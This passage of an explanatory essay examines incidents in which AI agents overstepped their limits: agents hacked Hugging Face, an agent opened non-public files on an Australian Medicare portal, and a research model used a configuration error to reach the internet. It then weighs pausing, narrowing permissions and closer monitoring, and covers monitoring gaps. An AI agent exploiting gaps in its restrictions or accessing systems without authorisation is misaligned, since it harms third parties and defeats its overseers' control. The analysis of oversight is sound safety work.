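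OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the part of the incident that took place on 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the detection on 19–20 July. For those events, the public relies mostly on the account of OpenAI, whose own supervision is in question, much as a supervisor relies on an agent's account of its own work.

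Another incident took longer to come to light. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. The company has since reviewed its models' activity more broadly and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

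### The pauses and what they cost

OpenAI first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them one by one. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

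A second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Both general pauses in training have therefore ended. OpenAI has not said how much they cost, but it wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

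OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its new monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Like the time limit for a rocket lost from tracking, this rule allows a short period of trust and then requires caution. On 27 June staff let the run continue without having shown that it was safe, which the rule would not allow for a critical alert.

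A backlog also does less harm under this rule than it did with Waymo's requests. If alerts arrive faster than staff can clear them, the remaining runs pause, which wastes computing time but doesn't block a road. However, the 30 minutes start only when the monitoring system detects something, so the rule doesn't protect against activity the system misses.

### Pausing, narrowing permissions or checking more closely

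A supervisor who doubts an agent can pause it, limit its access, or let it continue under closer checks. Suppose a serious incident would do 1,000 units of harm. The table shows the expected loss from each response at three probabilities of an incident, using invented figures for each response.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Loss at 1% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
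| Continue as before | 0 | None | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Check more closely | 2 | 50% | 7 | 27 | 102 |
| Narrow permissions | 10 | 80% | 12 | 20 | 50 |
| Pause | 40 | 100% | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With these figures, closer checks are best when the probability is between 0.4% and 2.7%, narrower permissions are best up to 15%, and a pause is best above that. If reports arrive so late that checks prevent only 10% of the harm, checking is never the best response, and the supervisor should leave the agent alone below about 1.25% and narrow its permissions above that.

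Pausing an agent is useful because it works before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Unlike an aircraft in flight, most software can stop safely, although an agent halted halfway through changing a database may leave the database unusable. A pause doesn't undo what the agent has already done, so OpenAI's staff also had to remove accounts that its agents had created. Pausing can also delay useful work, including safety research, which OpenAI prioritized when it moved work to its more secure systems.

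Narrowing permissions prevents harm without relying on anyone to notice it in time or on the agent to report it. Yan and colleagues call permissions and separate environments the first line of defence, with supervision for the risks that remain. The file-deletion example suggests letting an agent act alone where a mistake loses 1 unit and requiring it to ask first where a mistake may lose 5 or 50. But the July attack showed that agents can find gaps in their restrictions. Tighter limits can also make a task impossible, and OpenAI lists impossible tasks among the conditions that led to the attack. A supervisor who removes an agent's access should therefore also withdraw the tasks that need it.

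Unlike pausing an agent, checking it more closely lets the work continue and shows how the agent behaves under normal conditions. Closer checks suit a coding agent whose mistakes are frequent but small, show up within minutes and are easy to reverse. They are a poor choice when one mistake could be severe, or when most of the evidence comes from the agent itself.

OpenAI combined all three, pausing first and then restoring work with tighter limits and more monitoring. Pausing first makes sense when the cause is unknown, because work can resume after a pause but an attack on another company can't be undone. Deciding when to end the pause is harder. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and it fixed the flaws they found. Engineers can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, but they have no equivalent way to confirm that no others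 remain. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two organisations had not verified the fixes.
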